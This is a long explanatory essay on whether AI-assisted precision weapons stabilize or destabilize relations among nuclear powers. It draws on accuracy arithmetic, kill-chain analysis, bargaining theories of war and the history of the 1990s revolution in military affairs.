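# Will AI-enabled precision warfare stabilize or destabilize great-power relations?

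## Precise weapons, AI and what makes rivals stable

AI-enabled precision warfare combines weapons that steer themselves onto a chosen target with software that helps people find and choose targets. The United States, China and Russia, the great powers with the largest nuclear arsenals, are building both. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Belfer Center report by a Harvard study group, estimates that worldwide military spending on AI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2023, to $9.2 billion. Strategists have disagreed for decades about how accurate weapons affect relations between great powers. Some expect them to deter aggression, while others expect them to make war easier to start and, between nuclear powers, harder to contain.

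A precision-guided weapon is a bomb, missile or drone that corrects its course on the way to a chosen target. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) similarly distinguishes guided munitions, which can home on a target or aim-point after launch, from ordinary bombs, which can't correct their course after release. In May 1943, a British patrol bomber badly damaged a German submarine with a torpedo that steered by sound (Hallion, *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*). Laser-guided bombs arrived in the late 1960s. In May 1972, American jets used them to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, after dozens of aircraft had been lost in attacks on it over the previous seven years.

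### Measuring accuracy

Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle centred on the aim point within which half the shots land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate weapon.

Suppose a weapon destroys anything within R metres of where it lands and nothing farther away. The chance that one shot kills the target, which Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives from the ordinary bell curve of errors, is

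1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. For several shots, multiply the chances of missing. All n shots miss with probability 0.5^(n × (R/CEP)²), so a 90% chance of a kill takes about 3.3 × (CEP/R)² shots, rounded up. With R at 10 metres, the numbers come out like this:

| CEP | Chance that one shot kills | Shots for a 90% chance |
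|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 30 m | 7.4% | 30 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 94% | 1 |
| 3 m | 99.95% | 1 |

The number of shots needed falls roughly with the square of accuracy, so a weapon ten times as accurate needs about a hundredth of the shots. Hallion's calculations for unguided 2,000-pound bombs fit this pattern. To have a 90% chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet, bombers with the Korean War's CEP of 1,000 feet needed 1,100 bombs, while those with Vietnam's 400 feet needed 176. Accuracy improved 2.5 times and the bomb count fell 6.25 times, which is 2.5 squared. (His figure for the Second World War, 9,070 bombs at a CEP of 3,300 feet, is somewhat below what the square would give.) Greater accuracy also exposes fewer crews to enemy fire, since Hallion's figures put 550 aircraft on the Korean mission and 44 on the Vietnamese one, and fewer stray bombs fall on people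 nearby.

Accuracy also matters more than explosive power, which is why nuclear planners care about it. By Washburn's measure of an arsenal's ability to destroy hardened targets, doubling the yield of every warhead multiplies the arsenal's strength by 1.6, while halving every CEP multiplies it by 4. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of a quarter of a nautical mile has a 49% chance of destroying a target as hard as a concrete missile silo. With a CEP of one nautical mile, it takes sixteen of these warheads to reach the same chance.

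The rows for 30 and 5 metres come from the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that cost about $22,000 in 2007 dollars and uses satellite navigation to steer an otherwise unguided bomb. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives its CEP as 5 metres or less with a satellite signal and 30 metres or less without one. An enemy who jams the signal can therefore raise the number of bombs needed from one to as many as thirty. Something like this seems to have happened in Ukraine. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence institute RUSI, draws on leaked American documents in which Russian jamming appears to degrade these bombs. Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, did worse. Its success rate fell below 10% within months and Ukraine's military stopped using it, according to Ukrainian assessments in a Washington Post report carried by the Sun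 Journal.

The formula also holds only if the shots scatter evenly around the target and each shot's error is independent of the others. Washburn treats separately the case in which all shots share an error, for instance because the attacker has the target's location wrong. The shots then land close together in the wrong place. If the coordinates are 50 metres off, a weapon with a CEP of 3 metres and a lethal radius of 10 will miss every time, however many the attacker fires, while a weapon with a CEP of 100 metres will occasionally hit. The more precise the weapon, the more its effectiveness depends on the information it is given.

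### The kill chain, and the links that AI shortens

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to locate and target "anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), his remark became an unofficial slogan and grew into the six steps named in the title. Those steps now structure the American joint targeting manual, *JP 3-60* (2018).

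To *find* a missile launcher on a lorry in a forest, a satellite, aircraft or listening post must pick up a sign that something is there. To *fix* it, operators point more sensors at the spot, confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to aim a weapon. Then they *track* it, and if the lorry drives off and they lose it, they go back to fixing and perhaps to finding. To *target* it, officers check that a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims, estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and get approval. To *engage* is to send the order and fire. Finally, they *assess* the result, and after a confirmed miss they may shoot again. According to the manual, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on sensors, while targeting and engaging rely on people, forces and decisions.

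*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) opens its account of the kill chain with a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48, and by 3 there was a crater. The flight and the bomb took about twelve minutes of that hour, and the rest was spent on information and decisions. The bomb worked, but Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him eight months later.

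Militaries use AI mostly to shorten those 48 minutes. Image-recognition software scans satellite and drone pictures for vehicles and launchers, which analysts used to do by eye, and other programs merge feeds that once sat on separate screens. The Belfer Center notes that Ukraine used software from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence for long-range strikes around Kherson. In the target step, militaries use decision-support systems, software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports in *Beyond Targeting* (2026) that an American army corps using one such system, Maven, needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has spoken of cutting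 processes from hours or days to seconds, with humans still making the final choice.

Those figures measure labour and speed, not how often the proposed target is the right one, and the corps's result comes from a demonstration. The gains are also uneven. American planners still plan each day's air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, and CSET found that the main obstacle to changing this was getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

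In the engage step, AI can help drones hit their targets despite jamming. A human pilot steers most small attack drones by radio, so a jammer that cuts the link can defeat them. Drone makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have responded with onboard software that locks on to the image of a target and flies the last stretch without a pilot. Jamming has much less effect once the drone no longer needs a signal, though smoke, decoys and bad weather can still fool its camera.

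### What "stable" means

People use "strategic stability" to mean different things. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three meanings that the American negotiator Edward Warner had noticed in use. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations among states. Someone who warns that AI "threatens strategic stability" may therefore be predicting a nuclear war or only worse diplomatic relations.

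The narrow sense of strategic stability is the useful one here. It means that no nuclear rival feels pressed to strike first, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Washington and Moscow agreed on a similar definition in 1990, describing strategic stability as the absence of incentives for a first nuclear strike (Trenin 2019, *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*).

Stability between nuclear rivals depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If both sides have it, neither gains by going first. If one side's forces are vulnerable, the result is what the economist Thomas Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each government worries that the other is about to strike, knows that the other has the same worry, and so has a further reason not to wait. Kroenig (2021) points out in *Will Emerging Technology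 Cause Nuclear War?* that a leader who thinks he can disarm the enemy may be tempted to try, and a leader who fears being disarmed may fire while he still can.

Firing is the most drastic response to that fear, but governments also raise alert levels, move missiles and build new ones. Acton argues that all these responses are the same phenomenon on different timescales. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. The news helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba.

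Whether a balance is stable depends on more than hardware. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target. Such a missile is tempting to attack when it sits in a silo, because one or two attacking warheads can destroy many. The temptation mostly disappears when the same warheads are on a submarine that nobody can find.

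Deterrence, dissuading an opponent from attacking, comes in two forms. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail. For example, accurate anti-ship missiles along a coast make an invasion fleet unlikely to get through. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in return, as nuclear retaliation does, whether or not the attack would succeed. Accurate conventional weapons can serve either purpose, but they can also undermine deterrence. Chyba observes that missile defences might deter North Korea, which has few long-range missiles, and at the same time alarm China, whose planners could see them as a shield against whatever Chinese missiles survived an American first strike.

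### Frequency, escalation and arms racing

Even with the terms defined, the debate tends to merge three separate questions. The first is how often governments use force, which depends on their threshold for force, meaning how much must be at stake before they choose to use it. The second is how far fights escalate, or grow in intensity or scope, once they start. The third is whether rivals race to arm in peacetime, each buying weapons because the other does.

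Precision weapons could make force more common but escalation rarer, so whether they make relations "more stable" can depend on which of the two is meant. Cheap drones, for example, might lead two rivals to trade small strikes every year instead of once a decade, with neither going further because a lost drone leaves no dead pilot to avenge. The stability-instability paradox describes a real split of this kind, holding that stable nuclear deterrence makes smaller conventional fights seem safer to start. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on new military technologies, cite Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons have in their view deterred major Indian retaliation for attacks by armed groups that Pakistan sponsors. India's missile and drone strikes of May 2025 suggest that this protection has limits.

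Pessimists often combine arms races, incentives to strike first in crises, and costlier wars into a single forecast, which the ISSF, a scholarly review forum, describes as the emerging conventional wisdom. The ISSF reviews a collection by Todd Sechser, Neil Narang and Caitlin Talmadge that disputes this view. According to its publisher, Routledge, the collection examines the phases of a conflict separately, from peacetime competition through crisis to escalation. This approach is sounder because evidence that drones have not caused an arms race does little to show how they affect a crisis.

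Optimists hold that accurate weapons, and AI that finds targets for them, make aggression likely to fail and let a government punish an aggressor without destroying cities. They argue that an aggressor who expects this will not attack, and that a government can respond to an attack without using nuclear weapons.

Pessimists argue that the same weapons lower the threshold for using force, drawing governments into fights they would once have avoided. They add that between nuclear powers, accurate weapons threaten the forces each side needs to retaliate, and fast software leaves leaders less time to work out what is happening.

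Both camps start from the fact that force has become easier to use. Hallion argued in the 1990s that precision deters aggression because it gives leaders the freedom to strike near civilians, so an aggressor can no longer count on bystanders as a shield. A neighbour of the country with the weapons might see that freedom as a threat. Much therefore depends on who holds the weapons, and on whether making force easier to use shrinks the bargaining range, the set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to war.

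Most of the evidence comes from wars between unequal opponents. The United States and its allies bombed Iraq in 1991 and Bosnian Serb forces in 1995, and neither opponent could reply in kind. A nuclear rival could jam the bombs' guidance, blind the satellites, fire accurate missiles of its own and, as a last resort, use nuclear weapons. A strong state's readiness to strike a weak one may therefore be a poor guide to how it would treat an equal. The war in Ukraine is a closer comparison because Russia faces a capable opponent, and Trinkunas and Lin observe that precise strikes deep into enemy territory have so far not led to nuclear use. But because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, the war cannot test the pessimists' worst case, in which one nuclear power's accurate weapons start to threaten another's arsenal.

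## How the cost of fighting enters the decision to fight

The standard theory of why wars start only partly supports the idea that cheaper wars will be more common. It goes back to Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why governments fight at all. Most wars end in a settlement, and if the two sides had agreed on it beforehand, both would have saved what the war cost them. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to find a deal, not only why they wanted something badly enough to fight for it. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, report that this view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks.

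### Why there is usually a deal that beats war

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a strip of territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, whoever wins. On average, A gets p − a from war and B gets 1 − p − b. A prefers peace if its share is more than p − a, and B prefers peace if A's share is less than p + b. Both sides prefer any split between those two points to war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which has width a + b.

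Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, who can each pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The costs a and b are measured relative to the value of what is at stake. Ten thousand dead soldiers are an enormous cost in a quarrel over a fishing reef and a much smaller one if a government thinks its survival depends on the outcome. A government can therefore come to see the cost of a war as low because its weapons have improved or because it cares more about what is at stake.

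Suppose one side's probability of winning, p, is 0.5, and war costs each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. Both sides would then prefer any settlement that gives the first side between 0.4 and 0.6 of that value to fighting. If precise weapons cut both costs to 0.02, the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52. Lower costs of fighting don't cause war by themselves, because there are still settlements that both sides prefer.

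When the range is narrow, smaller errors can rule out a settlement. Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 55%, so their estimates add up to 0.1 too much. If the total costs of fighting are 0.2, there is still a split that both will accept, but if they are 0.04, there isn't. Fearon argues that this kind of disagreement led to the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing how it planned to fight, and they would have had little reason to believe it anyway. Military AI could make this problem worse. Satellites can be used to count missiles, but not to measure how well the software behind them finds targets, and a convincing demonstration would reveal to the enemy what to hide from.

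The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the states can divide the prize. Some prizes are hard to divide, like the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian war. Fearon thinks that states can usually get round this with payments or concessions on other matters. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem is commitment, because rivals could, for example, draw lots for an indivisible prize, but nothing would make the loser accept the result.

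Fearon also treats each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. For such a leader, the cost of fighting, a, is mostly the political damage from casualties, and drones may reduce that damage much more than they reduce the cost to the country as a whole.

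### When one side has to guess

If a deal almost always exists, states must sometimes fail to find it. One reason is that neither knows how much the other is willing to suffer. In Fearon's model, state A makes a single demand, and state B either accepts it or goes to war. In the simplest case, A knows its own cost of fighting but knows only that B's is equally likely to be any value between 0 and k.

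Say A demands p + d, which is d more than its chance of winning. B fights if its cost is less than d, so the chance of war is d/k. A's average result is

(1 − d/k)(p + d) + (d/k)(p − a) = p + d − d(d + a)/k

This is greatest when d = (k − a)/2, so A will run a risk of war equal to

(k − a)/2k

as long as a is smaller than k. If a is larger, A demands no more than p and there is no war. With p at 0.5, the numbers look like this:

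| A's cost | B's cost lies between | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.55 | 25% |
| 0.02 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.59 | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0 and 0.04 | 0.51 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0 and 0.12 | 0.51 | 8% |

When only A's cost of fighting falls, A demands more and accepts a larger risk that B will refuse, which raises the chance of war from 25% to 45%. When both sides' costs fall fivefold, the chance returns to 25%. When only B's costs fall, war becomes less likely because A has to be more careful. In this model, drones therefore raise the risk of war when they lower costs only for a state that wants to change the map, and reduce it when they lower costs only for its neighbour.

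A can't find out how much B is willing to suffer by asking, because B gets a better deal by claiming to be ready to fight, whether or not it is. Fearon shows that in this model talk alone changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg. Costly actions, such as mobilising troops, are easier to believe, but they bring their own risk of war.

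The weakness of these numbers is that k sets both how high B's cost might be and how unsure A is about it. If A knew that B's cost was between 0.1 and 0.2, it would demand p + 0.1, B would always accept, and the chance of war would be zero even with A's own cost at 0.02. What A knows about B's cost can therefore matter more than A's own cost of fighting.

This matters for nuclear powers because each knows that a war could be ruinous for the other. Suppose that a nuclear war would cost each side ten times the value of the prize, and that any war between them has a 1% chance of becoming nuclear. That adds 0.1 to each side's costs, however cheap the drones are, and the 45% chance of war in the table drops to zero. But if both governments put the chance of nuclear war at 0.1%, the chance of war is 40%. In this model, cheap precise weapons are dangerous between nuclear powers mainly if they persuade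 leaders that a war would stay conventional, which is the stability-instability paradox.

The exact percentages mean little, and nobody can check them against a particular war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke compares explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### When it pays to strike first

States can also fail to reach a deal because they can't trust each other to keep it. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff around. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

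Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing a disputed stake. A wins a war 57.5% of the time if it strikes first and 42.5% of the time if B does, and the cost of fighting to each side equals 10% of the stake's value. A will hold back only if peace gives it at least 57.5 − 10 = 47.5% of the stake. B will hold back only if A's share is at most 42.5 + 10 = 52.5%. Any split that gives A between 47.5% and 52.5% satisfies both, so peace can last.

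If the costs are halved to 0.05 each, A wants at least 0.525 and B will allow A at most 0.475, so no split satisfies both. In general, no peaceful split can hold when striking first, rather than being struck first, raises A's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs, a + b. Peace fails here even though the costs fell equally for both sides, because their total is now smaller than the advantage of striking first.

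The condition applies only if striking first improves the odds of winning. Fearon notes that if attackers merely have lower costs of fighting than defenders, the range of settlements both sides would accept narrows, but the trap doesn't arise. He suggests that weapons that make both total victory and total defeat more likely could even make war rarer, because leaders who care most about survival would find it too dangerous.

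Whether precise weapons encourage a first strike depends on what they can destroy. Missiles that can destroy aircraft on the runway increase the advantage of striking first, while small mobile launchers reduce it because they are hard to find.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has ever been large enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages make other problems worse by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides would prefer to war. In 1914, for example, a few steps towards mobilisation were enough to commit both sides. An expected shift in power creates a similar problem of trust, because a state that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

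### When costlier war means more conflict

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that making war more expensive can make it more likely. In their model, two states each hold part of a disputed territory. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to send troops into the other's part. If only one does, the other can give way or fight. If both do, there is a war. A state can't recall its troops once it has sent them, and neither state knows how much money and reputation the other would lose by sending troops.

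A lone challenger claims as much land as the other side will give up to avoid fighting, so war happens only when both states challenge at once. A higher cost of war discourages challenges by making that war worse, but it also encourages them because a state facing a lone challenger will give up more. Baliga and Sjöström show which effect is larger when the two states are equally matched. This depends on the cost of war, as a fraction of the territory's value, plus the increase in the probability of winning that comes from moving first. If this sum is below one half, a higher cost of war leads to more conflict. If it is above one half, a state facing a lone challenger would already give up everything, so raising the cost further only deters challenges.

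For instance, if war costs 0.3 and moving first adds 0.1 to the odds of winning, lowering the cost of war reduces conflict. If war costs 0.8, as it might between nuclear powers, lowering the cost increases conflict until the cost and the first-move advantage add up to one half. This suggests that the usual worry that lowering the cost of war leads to more conflict is most justified where war would be most destructive.

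But precise weapons might both lower the cost of war and raise the advantage of moving first. If each changes by 0.05, their sum stays the same, so a state facing a lone challenger gives up exactly as much as before. The lower cost of a clash, however, leads both states to challenge more often, whichever side of one half they're on.

In the model, states also have two different reasons to challenge a rival. When the cost of fighting is high, they challenge because they expect the other side to back down, as in a game of chicken. When the cost is low and moving first brings a large advantage, they challenge because they fear the other side will. Weapons that are cheap and work best when used early would shift the motive from bluffing towards fear.

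The main problem with this argument is that real challengers can back down, as Khrushchev did in 1962 when he took his missiles out of Cuba. The basic model also assumes that the states meet only once, and it leaves out surprise attacks that start a war automatically. Baliga and Sjöström point out that states that feared such attacks could act out of fear even when war was very costly.

### The price of a threat

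Governments rarely go straight from bargaining to war. They first put forces on alert, call up reservists and send ships. Slantchev argues in *Military Threats* that these moves can convince an opponent and can even make war less likely than other ways of applying pressure. But they are expensive, especially when the aim is to frighten the opponent rather than fight, so a leader may decide it's easier to settle the matter by force.

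If that's right, the choice between war and threats depends on their relative costs. Weapons that made fighting cheaper but not mobilisation would favour war, while weapons that made it cheaper to put real firepower in place would favour threats. Slantchev warns, however, that token threats don't work, and that a powerful state may have to mobilise far more than the dispute seems to deserve. His model covers a single confrontation between two rational states, and he is reluctant to draw policy advice from it.

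RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation finished in 2023, applies a model of this kind to autonomous weapons, with two major powers confronting each other over a third country. According to its author, such weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting, or raising the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, but each would give America's rivals slightly more reason to attack a third country. The author advises the United States to look for technology that improves its odds of winning and makes it cheaper to mobilise, and to put less weight on making the fighting cheaper. This would make its promises to defend others more credible. The advice fits Slantchev's point that threats are costly.

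The dissertation also looked at public opinion in Russia. In the scenario it used, robotic weapons made no significant difference to support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the largest influence. This is some evidence that robots don't make the public keener on war, though a single scenario can't rule out an effect in others. It's weak evidence about what a Russian government would do, since the Kremlin doesn't need much public support to start a war.

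### Opponents who put the cost back

The discussion so far has treated the cost of war as fixed, except that new weapons lower it. Gartzke (2019) argues in *Blood and robots* that the cost won't stay low, because the opponent also affects it.

He starts from the idea that wars settle disputes partly by showing how much each side is willing to suffer. A government that risks only machines shows very little of that willingness. Its opponent may suspect, perhaps rightly, that it joined the fight only because it had little to lose. Fighting therefore becomes more frequent and less decisive. In Fearon's terms, the fighting does not reveal the private information that caused the war.

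When only one side has the machines, the other gains little by destroying them, since their owner will replace them. The side without machines can concede or find people to hurt. Gartzke recalls that a Somali warlord got President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. If no soldiers are within reach, the remaining targets are political leaders, allies and civilians.

When both sides have machines, the same logic applies after one army of robots has beaten the other. The loser can refuse to give in and build more robots. To stop this, the winner has to destroy the factories or, if that fails, threaten people. This is worrying for great powers because a war that began as a cheap exchange of drones would move towards strikes on each other's industry and then cities, at which point nuclear retaliation becomes a serious possibility.

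Gartzke admits that there has never been a war without human combatants, so this is a prediction from theory. It depends on machines replacing soldiers, but in Ukraine they have mostly been added to a war in which soldiers still die in large numbers and which has been costly for everyone involved. His argument also allows for restraint, because if both sides can see that the fighting will move on to cities, they have a strong reason to settle before it does.

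### Would the same complaint condemn the Geneva Conventions?

In 2011 the peace scholar David Cortwright wrote that anything that makes war seem easier or cheaper is dangerous. The economist David Friedman (2011), in *Drones, Geneva Convention, and Other Ambiguous Goods*, called this a legitimate argument but noted that it applies to far more than drones. The Geneva Conventions are meant to lower the human toll of war by protecting prisoners and the wounded. The old custom of parole also lowered it, by letting a captured soldier go home if he promised not to fight.

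Friedman says that any such change makes each war less harmful but also leads to more wars. Theory can't establish which effect is larger in general, because that depends on how much the number of wars rises as each becomes less harmful. In a later version of the post he adds that cheaper machines favour rich states, which are reluctant to lose soldiers and can afford to replace them with equipment.

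Fearon's model allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. In the table above, cutting A's cost from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the chance of war from 25% to 45%. Each side's expected loss is the chance of war multiplied by its average cost in the wars that happen. A's expected loss falls by almost two thirds, from 0.025 to 0.009. B's more than triples, from 0.006 to 0.020, because A now makes demands that B is more likely to fight over. The total hardly changes, so on these numbers weapons that lower one side's cost of fighting do little to reduce the harm of war and mostly shift it onto the other side.

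Roggeveen (2009), in *Do robots start wars?*, made a similar objection two years before Friedman, arguing that body armour and better battlefield medicine also reduce deaths in war and nobody wants to give them up. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, accepts the comparison but doesn't think it refutes the worry about drones. If battlefield medicine were worse, he says, there would presumably be fewer wars, and people overlook this because medicine seems so benign. He adds that a new weapon lowers the cost of war for the first country to have it, but the cost may rise again once its rivals have it too, whereas medicine keeps the cost lower even when everyone has it.

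In Fearon's model, this difference favours medicine. When the costs of fighting fall equally for both sides, war remains just as likely but does less harm. The exception is a rivalry in which striking first gives an advantage, where lower costs for both sides can leave no deal that both would keep.

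## What the "revolution in military affairs" predicted and what happened

In the 1990s, American defence analysts argued that sensors, computer networks and precision weapons were transforming war. They called the change a revolution in military affairs (RMA), and many expected it to bring quick victories and fewer wars.

### The Soviet origins

The idea came from Soviet officers who feared losing an advantage. From the late 1960s the Soviet Union had spent heavily on tanks, armoured vehicles and aircraft. By the late 1970s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who headed the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, believed this buildup had greatly reduced the danger of a NATO attack. Accurate American weapons threatened to make that investment worthless.

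Soviet theorists feared what they called a "reconnaissance-strike complex". *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) describes this as a system in which automated command links precise munitions to wide-area sensors almost in real time. Soviet writers expected such systems to reach ten times deeper behind the front than weapons had in the Second World War. They also expected each shot to have a 60 to 90% chance of destroying its target, which by the accuracy formula given earlier requires a CEP of between about half and nine-tenths of the weapon's lethal radius. In May 1984 Ogarkov wrote that conventional weapons would become at least ten times as destructive and approach weapons of mass destruction in their effects.

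Meanwhile, Ogarkov was losing faith in nuclear weapons. *Marshal Ogarkov on Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces his writings from 1977 to 1985. He held that either side could still inflict unacceptable damage after suffering a nuclear attack, so only "suicides" would gamble on striking first. He also insisted that any limited nuclear war would inevitably become general, whereas a conventional war merely "could" escalate. This view comes close to the stability-instability paradox.

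FitzGerald cites growing evidence that from 1977 the Soviet Union was working towards an option to fight a war without nuclear weapons. Ogarkov's colleague Marshal Viktor Kulikov did not share his view of the risks, and wrote in 1984 that a new world war would end in nuclear catastrophe whatever weapons it began with. Much of this evidence consists of small wording changes in published texts that also served as propaganda, so it is a better guide to what Soviet officers would print than to what they would have done.

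### A safer way to defend Europe

American planners became interested in the same weapons for a different reason. NATO had fewer tanks than the Soviet bloc and relied on threatening to use nuclear weapons if it was losing. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, that threat became harder to believe. In 1975 a Pentagon study concluded that conventional weapons with a "near zero miss" could replace nuclear ones in a wide range of circumstances.

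Three years later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find armoured vehicles moving up behind the front, and missiles would scatter self-guiding bomblets over them within minutes. By the end of 1982 tests in New Mexico had shown this was feasible. In 1986 NATO's military committee endorsed the approach, hoping to avoid an early decision to use nuclear weapons.

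But American generals still included nuclear weapons in their plans. Dima Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* describes the thinking of General Donn Starry, the "father" of the US Army's deep-attack doctrine. Starry expected strikes on the second wave of Soviet troops to give the army time to get political leaders' permission to fire battlefield nuclear weapons.

The fullest statement of the hopes for peace is *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988), the report of the Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy, chaired by the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter and the Pentagon official Fred Iklé. *Discriminate Deterrence* argued that the United States could not rely on threats that would lead to its own destruction if carried out. Precise conventional weapons could take over many missions from nuclear ones and, after 2000, stop an invasion far from the front. Deterrence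 would rest more on denial, and on a threat that a president might carry out. The commission still wanted to keep the nuclear threat, including the ability to stop a massive invasion with small nuclear strikes if necessary.

It also called for conventional counter-offensives deep into enemy territory. A Soviet general could hardly have distinguished the forces for such a counter-offensive from the forces for the attack he feared. To him, conventional weapons with effects like those of nuclear weapons meant that NATO could wreck his army without going nuclear, which it had always hesitated to do. Chinese military theorists later found this attractive. In 2001 Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi wrote that such weapons had a strategic effect similar to that of nuclear weapons without the huge political risk of crossing the nuclear threshold.

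The Soviet Union never built a full reconnaissance-strike complex. It was as much as a decade behind in computing, and Mikhail Gorbachev chose to repair the economy instead. Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that studies long-term military competition. In December 1990 he told his analyst Andrew Krepinevich to set aside his work on the military balance in Europe and study the revolution that Soviet theorists had been describing. War with Iraq began before Krepinevich had finished.

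### The 1991 Gulf War and its readers

In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs, flew 2% of the sorties and struck 40% of the strategic targets. American analysts later calculated that a ton of guided munitions was typically as effective as 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones. Yet less than 8% of the munitions used in the air campaign were guided, and American aircraft dropped more than 210,000 unguided ones.

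The guided weapons worked best against stationary targets. Iraq fired its Scud missiles from mobile launchers, and American forces almost never managed to destroy them, even when a launch revealed the launcher's position to nearby aircrews. Watts concludes that most parts of a reconnaissance-strike complex were present in 1991, but nobody had yet joined them into a system that could hit a fleeting target.

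Soviet observers thought the 1991 Gulf War was the first in which one side combined reconnaissance, communications and strikes in a single system. Krepinevich, whose assessment began to circulate in July 1992, compared the war to the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where the British first used tanks in large numbers. The comparison implied that the Gulf War was an early trial of methods that would become far more powerful. Marshall speculated in 1993 that long-range precision strike might become the dominant way of fighting.

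*Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs* (Metz and Kievit, 1995), a study for the US Army War College, mentions that the Americans in the Gulf War may simply have been the best-trained army in the last phase of an older revolution, the armoured warfare that Germany introduced in 1939. If so, the war was little evidence of what would happen when two well-trained armies both had precise weapons.

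### What the sceptics doubted

Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution made the broadest case against the RMA in the late 1990s, in *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*. He accepted that weapons would keep improving, but he did not accept that the pace had increased. Armed forces had absorbed helicopters, laser-guided bombs and spy satellites since the 1940s, and he saw no clear sign that weapons were improving faster in the 1990s than in the 1960s.

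O'Hanlon's main objection concerned sensors, because a fast network is useful only if the information it carries is right. In the 1991 Gulf War, weather, dust and smoke degraded infrared and laser systems, and the radar on advanced fighters had trouble telling tanks from trucks. The Iraqis had not even tried to counter the newest munitions. In Mogadishu between 1992 and 1994, American forces found and destroyed only about 2 of the 60 mortars that fired. "We had information dominance in Somalia," said Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general. O'Hanlon thought General Fogleman's prediction about finding anything that moves might come true for tanks and ships, but he did not expect it to hold for soldiers in a forest or missiles hidden in trucks and caves.

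He also noted that self-guiding munitions work best while an enemy is attacking, when its vehicles are in the open and separate from friendly troops and civilians. Once the attackers dig in, they are much harder to pick out. The weapons therefore favour a defender who is ready in advance, which is good for stability. But they would do less for a country that the United States had not promised to defend and might help only after weeks of debate.

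The political scientist Stephen Biddle put more weight on skill. He argued that American technology was so deadly in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as piling loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. Troops who spread out, use cover and move in small groups can survive even very accurate fire, because most terrain offers somewhere to hide, though the Kuwaiti desert offered less than most. He also cited the fighting in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in March 2002, where American surveillance had found fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before the infantry came into contact with them.

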